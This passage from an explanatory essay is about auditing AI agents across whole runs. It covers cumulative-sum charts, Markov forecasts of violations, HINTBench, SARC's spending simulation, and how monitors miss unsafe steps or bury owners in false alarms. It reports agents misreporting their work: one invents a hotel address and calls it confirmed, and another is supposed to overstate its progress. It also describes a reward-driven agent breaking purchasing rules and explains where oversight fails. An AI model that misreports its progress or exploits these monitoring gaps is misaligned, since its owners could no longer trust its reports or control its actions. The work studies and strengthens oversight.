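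Flagging copies at random does not solve this problem. To have a 95% chance of flagging the run of 6,000 at least once, the program would have to flag about one copy in 2,000, which would also give it a 71% chance of flagging the run of 2,500. Also showing the program the last three steps doesn't help, because three copies in a row look the same in December as in January.

The proof applies whenever the same steps can add up to an acceptable or an unacceptable total. It does not apply to a password, because a single disclosure is already unacceptable. The missing information is also very small, since a counter that goes up to 2,500 needs only 12 bits. A check that uses such a counter can run before every step, but it is a run-level check because its result depends on the earlier copies.

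### The audit, in order

For the shop, an audit of the whole run would go like this:

1. Name the protected quantity. Nobody can count "privacy", but anyone can count the customers whose records are in the log.
2. Fix the baseline, here the empty log on 1 January, and keep it there at every review.
3. Recompute the quantity from raw records, by counting the log's entries instead of relying on the agent's summaries.
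4. Track the total since the baseline, next to what the agent has gained in return.
5. Set an alarm level before the run starts.
6. When the alarm sounds, or at a fixed date, have someone judge the accumulated change as a single proposal.

The third stage depends on what the software records. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes building rules into the software around an agent. Every logged action must show who asked for it, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, what tool and authority that agent used, and which rules the software checked. When one agent delegates to another, the log must keep the second agent's full entries rather than a summary.

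Auditors need the full entries because totals are hard to combine. If ten agents each report copying 600 customers' records, they may have exposed 6,000 people or the same 600 people ten times, and an auditor can tell which only by checking the entries.

In the last stage, the owner's answer depends a lot on the wording of the question. It is easy to say yes to "The log grew from 5,500 records to 6,000 this month. Should the agent carry on?" The question should instead present the whole exchange, 6,000 exposed records for 1,000 hours of staff time, and let the owner accept only part of it, such as a log of 2,500 records.

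### Small shifts in noisy measurements

Counting is enough when the quantity is exact and the owner has a limit in mind. Other protected values, such as honesty in an agent's progress reports, can only be measured roughly. An auditor can recompute the true figure for each report and note how far the agent overstated it, but honest reports also contain small errors in both directions, so a small overstatement in one report isn't evidence of dishonesty.

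Factories have long had the same difficulty with machines that slip slightly out of adjustment. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method now called the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. After each measurement, the inspector updates a running sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far the latest measurement lies above its normal level, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical size of ordinary variation). Subtracting the allowance k at each step tends to bring the sum S(t) back to zero when the variation is ordinary. The alarm sounds when S(t) passes a level h. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of good measurements doesn't hide a later bad spell.

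*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with simulated measurements that average 50 and have a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh measurement, the average rises to about 56.5. A conventional "three-sigma" alarm sounds only when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from normal, here below 35 or above 65. None of the next eight measurements goes that far. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the cumulative sum behaves as follows:

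| Measurement | Standard deviations above normal | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

One example could be luck, so the averages are more informative. These are for charts that watch for both rises and falls:

| Lasting shift in the average | Measurements until a three-sigma alarm | Measurements until a CUSUM alarm |
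|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| Half a standard deviation | 155 | 38 |
| One standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| Three standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of half a standard deviation four times as fast as checking each measurement separately, and it gives fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to catch a large jump, so inspectors often use both methods.

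An owner concerned only about rises needs a one-sided chart. Maghsoodloo's *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (2013) gives a formula for its average delay. With the same k and h, the chart again takes about 38 measurements to find the half-deviation shift, but gives a false alarm only once in about 938 measurements. A one-sided three-sigma alarm takes about 161 measurements to find the same shift and gives a false alarm once in 741.

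A smaller k would detect so small a shift sooner. As Bourazas explains in *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the ideal k is half the shift one wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. With k = 0.25, and h raised to about 8.5 to keep the false-alarm rate the same, the delay falls to about 31.

The advantage also appears outside simulations. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares a cumulative-sum chart with a single-observation chart on escalator faults and repairs. The single-observation chart never detected the change, even at a setting loose enough to give a false alarm every 50 observations. The cumulative-sum chart would have raised an alarm by the 16th observation, even at a setting strict enough to give a false alarm only about every 3,000 observations.

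### The chart in the shop

A log of 2,500 records a year has room for just under seven copies a day. Suppose the daily number has a standard deviation of three, and the agent's average rises by half of that, or 1.5 copies a day. Over a year, the rise would add nearly 550 records. The one-sided chart detects it after 38 days on average, when the agent has made about 57 extra copies. Waiting for a single day with an extreme number of copies takes 161 days on average, and the agent makes about 240 extra copies in that time.

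The agent in the original example makes about sixteen copies a day, so the chart would probably raise an alarm on the second day, but only if the owner defines "normal" as the pace she would accept. If she instead uses the agent's own average for January, sixteen a day is the baseline, and the chart raises only occasional false alarms all year.

The chart also responds to how fast the log grows, not to its size. If the agent keeps to the permitted pace, the log passes 2,500 records at the start of the second year without setting off an alarm. So the shop needs a separate limit on the total number of records, with the chart as an early warning.

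The chart is more valuable for the progress reports, where no plain count exists, but it is slow. If the agent begins to overstate its progress by half a standard deviation, detection takes 38 weekly reports on average, or almost nine months. Checking daily figures would shorten this to 38 days. After correcting the fault, the auditor can restart the sum at h/2 instead of zero, in case the correction has failed. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

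### Forecasting a violation

An alarm on a total sounds after some harm has built up. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose test of single-step judges was described earlier, tried to predict a violation before it happens. Their method reduces everything an agent has done to three facts: the most sensitive data it has touched, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk states, from "safe" to "violated". For example, an agent that has read sensitive data and written a file is in the "mild" state, while one that has read sensitive data and then done something irreversible over a network is in the "violated" state.

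The next stage is to count how often agents moved from one state to another, using 2,375 steps from 285 recorded runs:

| State now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

The forecast combines these probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. An agent in the mild state has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step. It could also stay in the mild state and violate one step later (74% × 13%, or 9.6%), or move to the elevated state and violate from there (13% × 7%, or 0.9%). The total chance of a violation within two steps is about 24%, and the researchers give 46% within five.

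Each of four kinds of task has its own table because the differences between them are large. In communication tasks, an agent in the mild state has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance is below 5% from any state. A monitor looks up the forecast after each step and intervenes if the probability of a violation passes a threshold.

On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). It gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. The single-step judge caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

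The comparison favors the monitor because the rules that define its risk states also determined which runs counted as violations, while the judge had to infer what a violation was. The type of task also largely predicts whether a run ends in a violation. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs did, compared with six of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without examining any actions, would have caught 96.8% of the violations in the full collection and flagged 11.7% of the safe runs, which is about as good as the monitor.

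The runs averaged only 8.3 steps, and almost all came from one model, Claude Sonnet. Nineteen runs with the smaller Claude Haiku looked similar, but that is too few to be sure.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from their table of states, in which an agent can never return to a lower state, every state has some chance of leading to a higher one, and no state represents a finished task. With a 7% risk at each step, an agent in the critical state has less than a 0.1% chance of getting through 100 more steps without a violation. Any agent with a constant risk, however small, would also eventually violate safety if it never stopped. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that real agents complete their tasks and stop.

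In the shop's case, the state records the most sensitive data the agent has touched but not how much of it. The first copy would probably put the agent in the mild state and the other 5,999 would leave it there, so the monitor would raise the alarm at the first copy or not at all. Adding the size of the log to the state would fix this, but it would require collecting enough runs with large logs to estimate the new probabilities.

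### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An auditor who finds that a run went wrong as a whole will usually want to know where the trouble started. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can find that point. It contains 596 records of agent runs, averaging 24 steps, in which no attacker was involved but the agent might have done something dangerous by itself. In one record, the agent fails to look up a hotel's address, then gives the user an address anyway and calls it confirmed. Most of the records are synthetic, and 60 reconstruct cases from company audits.

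The models had to decide whether a run was unsafe, then find the risky steps and name the type of failure. The table gives F1 scores on the synthetic runs. An F1 score ranges from 0 to 100, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is unsafe | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps | 59 | 90 |
| Find them and choose among five types | 46 | 82 |
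| Find them and choose among twelve subtypes | 36 | 73 |

No model in the main comparison scored above 37 on the hardest task, and giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help. The scoring was generous, since an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct, and that window covers more than a quarter of a 24-step run. The researchers also removed the 29% of candidate runs on which their three annotators disagreed, although real audits include such ambiguous cases.

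Models did even worse when they received only the part of the run up to the first risky action. The best score was 64, and the models tended to call these partial runs safe. Auditing a finished run is therefore easier than auditing one in progress, but it may come too late to prevent the harm.

All of these tasks are designed for runs that contain a risky step. In the shop, the only candidate is copy 2,501, which looks like all the others. A model told to find the risky step might name an unusual-looking copy instead, and the owner might then correct that copy without changing the policy. The auditor would help more by reporting when the total passed the limit and how fast it was growing.

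### Checks during the run or audits afterwards

SARC's simulation compares the two approaches. An agent places 1,000 orders for a company and earns its reward by spending as much as possible, so it has an incentive to break the rules. Orders above €50,000 need approval, new suppliers need a review, and purchasing should slow down when spending over the previous 24 hours reaches €475,000. Besanson ran the simulation 50 times under each arrangement, and the figures are averages per 1,000 orders.

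| Arrangement | Large orders placed without approval | Times spending exceeded the 24-hour limit | New suppliers not reviewed | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the orders | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Check each order's size first | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Check each order's size and supplier first | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC: the same checks, plus slowing down when total spending is too high | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

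The middle rows illustrate the proof at the start of this section. The checks on single orders work perfectly and every large order gets its approval, yet total spending goes over the limit almost as often as it does without advance checks. Only a response to the running total reduces the overruns much, cutting them by 89.5%. About 99 overruns remain because SARC slows the agent down only after a completed order has crossed the limit.

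Besanson cautions that the zeros depend on the assumption that the checks never fail, and that any other system that slowed purchasing at the same point should do about as well. The spending limit was also very tight for this company. At an average of about €10,000 per order, fewer than 50 orders would reach it.

Auditing afterwards did nothing to prevent violations in the simulation, but how much a delay costs depends on the value at risk. Suppose the shop's owner audits the log by hand, each audit takes half an hour, and the agent stops copying once an audit finds more than 2,500 records. In the worst case, the agent passes the limit just after an audit. With the harm figures used earlier, the yearly costs in minutes are:

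| Audits | Owner's time | Most records over the limit | Loss from those records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1,560 | 115 | 27 | 1,587 |
| Monthly | 360 | 500 | 500 | 860 |
| Quarterly | 120 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 4,620 |

Monthly audits make the most sense in this example because going slightly over the limit does little harm. A program that counts the entries before each copy would be better still, and the owner would then only have to judge the total. A step that can do irreversible damage by itself, such as a large payment to a fraudulent supplier, must be checked beforehand because any later audit would be too late.

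### False alarms

In the simulation, SARC sends 160 cases to a person for every 1,000 orders. Each takes six minutes on average, for a total of sixteen hours of work. Under the rules, a person should see these cases, but false alarms take up the same time without any benefit, and they accumulate over a run just as risks do.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how quickly false alarms accumulate over a run. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag 40% of safe runs with ten steps and 64% of those with twenty. Over the shop's 6,000 steps, a false alarm is practically certain. To keep the chance of a false alarm during the year to 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one safe step in 117,000.

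A monitor that scores well in testing can still miss unsafe attempts at the alarm threshold chosen for it. Gao tested monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output. One monitor rated a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Gao considers this result tentative because the test required at least 40 such cases. In the same test, two monitors set for a 10% false alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20%.

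Judging whole runs keeps false alarms from building up but makes the monitor harder to test. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that a threshold gives no more than 5% false alarms. If each case is a year-long run, hardly any owner has 59. This is a good reason to rely on counts and limits where possible, since counting log entries doesn't require this calibration.

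Each extra quantity monitored also adds false alarms. One cumulative-sum chart with daily measurements gives a false alarm about every two and a half years. Ten independent charts give one about every three months, which is probably bearable. A hundred would give about two every three weeks, and an owner who gets used to dismissing alarms may dismiss a real one.

### What an audit can miss

An audit covers only what somebody thought to measure. The owner who counts records in the log will not notice if the agent starts sharing customers' complaints in a staff chat, or if its replies get a little colder every month. She could occasionally ask someone who does not know what she measures to compare the shop with how it was in January and list what has changed. That person may still miss a slow change, and can make the comparison only if she has kept enough material from January.

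Harm can also be spread across several agents that each stay within their own limits. The auditor therefore has to add up everything done on the owner's behalf, including work by other agents that the owner's agents called on. Besanson warns that in a long chain of delegation, each action may be traceable while its connection to the person who started the chain becomes unclear. Agents outside the company are harder still to audit, because the owner may have no right to see their records. HINTBench includes only single-agent runs, so it offers little guidance on auditing several agents together.

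*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. As a result, reading an agent's stated reasoning may also become less useful to auditors. They can count log entries without that reasoning, but they may well need it to decide whether the agent filled the log innocently or on purpose.

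Finally, reviewers get used to gradual change, as the shuttle engineers did with damaged seals. Suppose the owner receives a monthly report on the log, which grows from 500 records to 1,000 in February, an increase of 100%, and from 5,500 to 6,000 in December, an increase of 9%. On the harm curve used earlier, February's copies add 1,500 minutes of harm and December's add 11,500, but someone who compares each report only with the previous one would conclude that the problem was fading. The report should therefore show the change since 1 January and the harm that change has added. The owner should also occasionally give the report to someone who has never seen the log.
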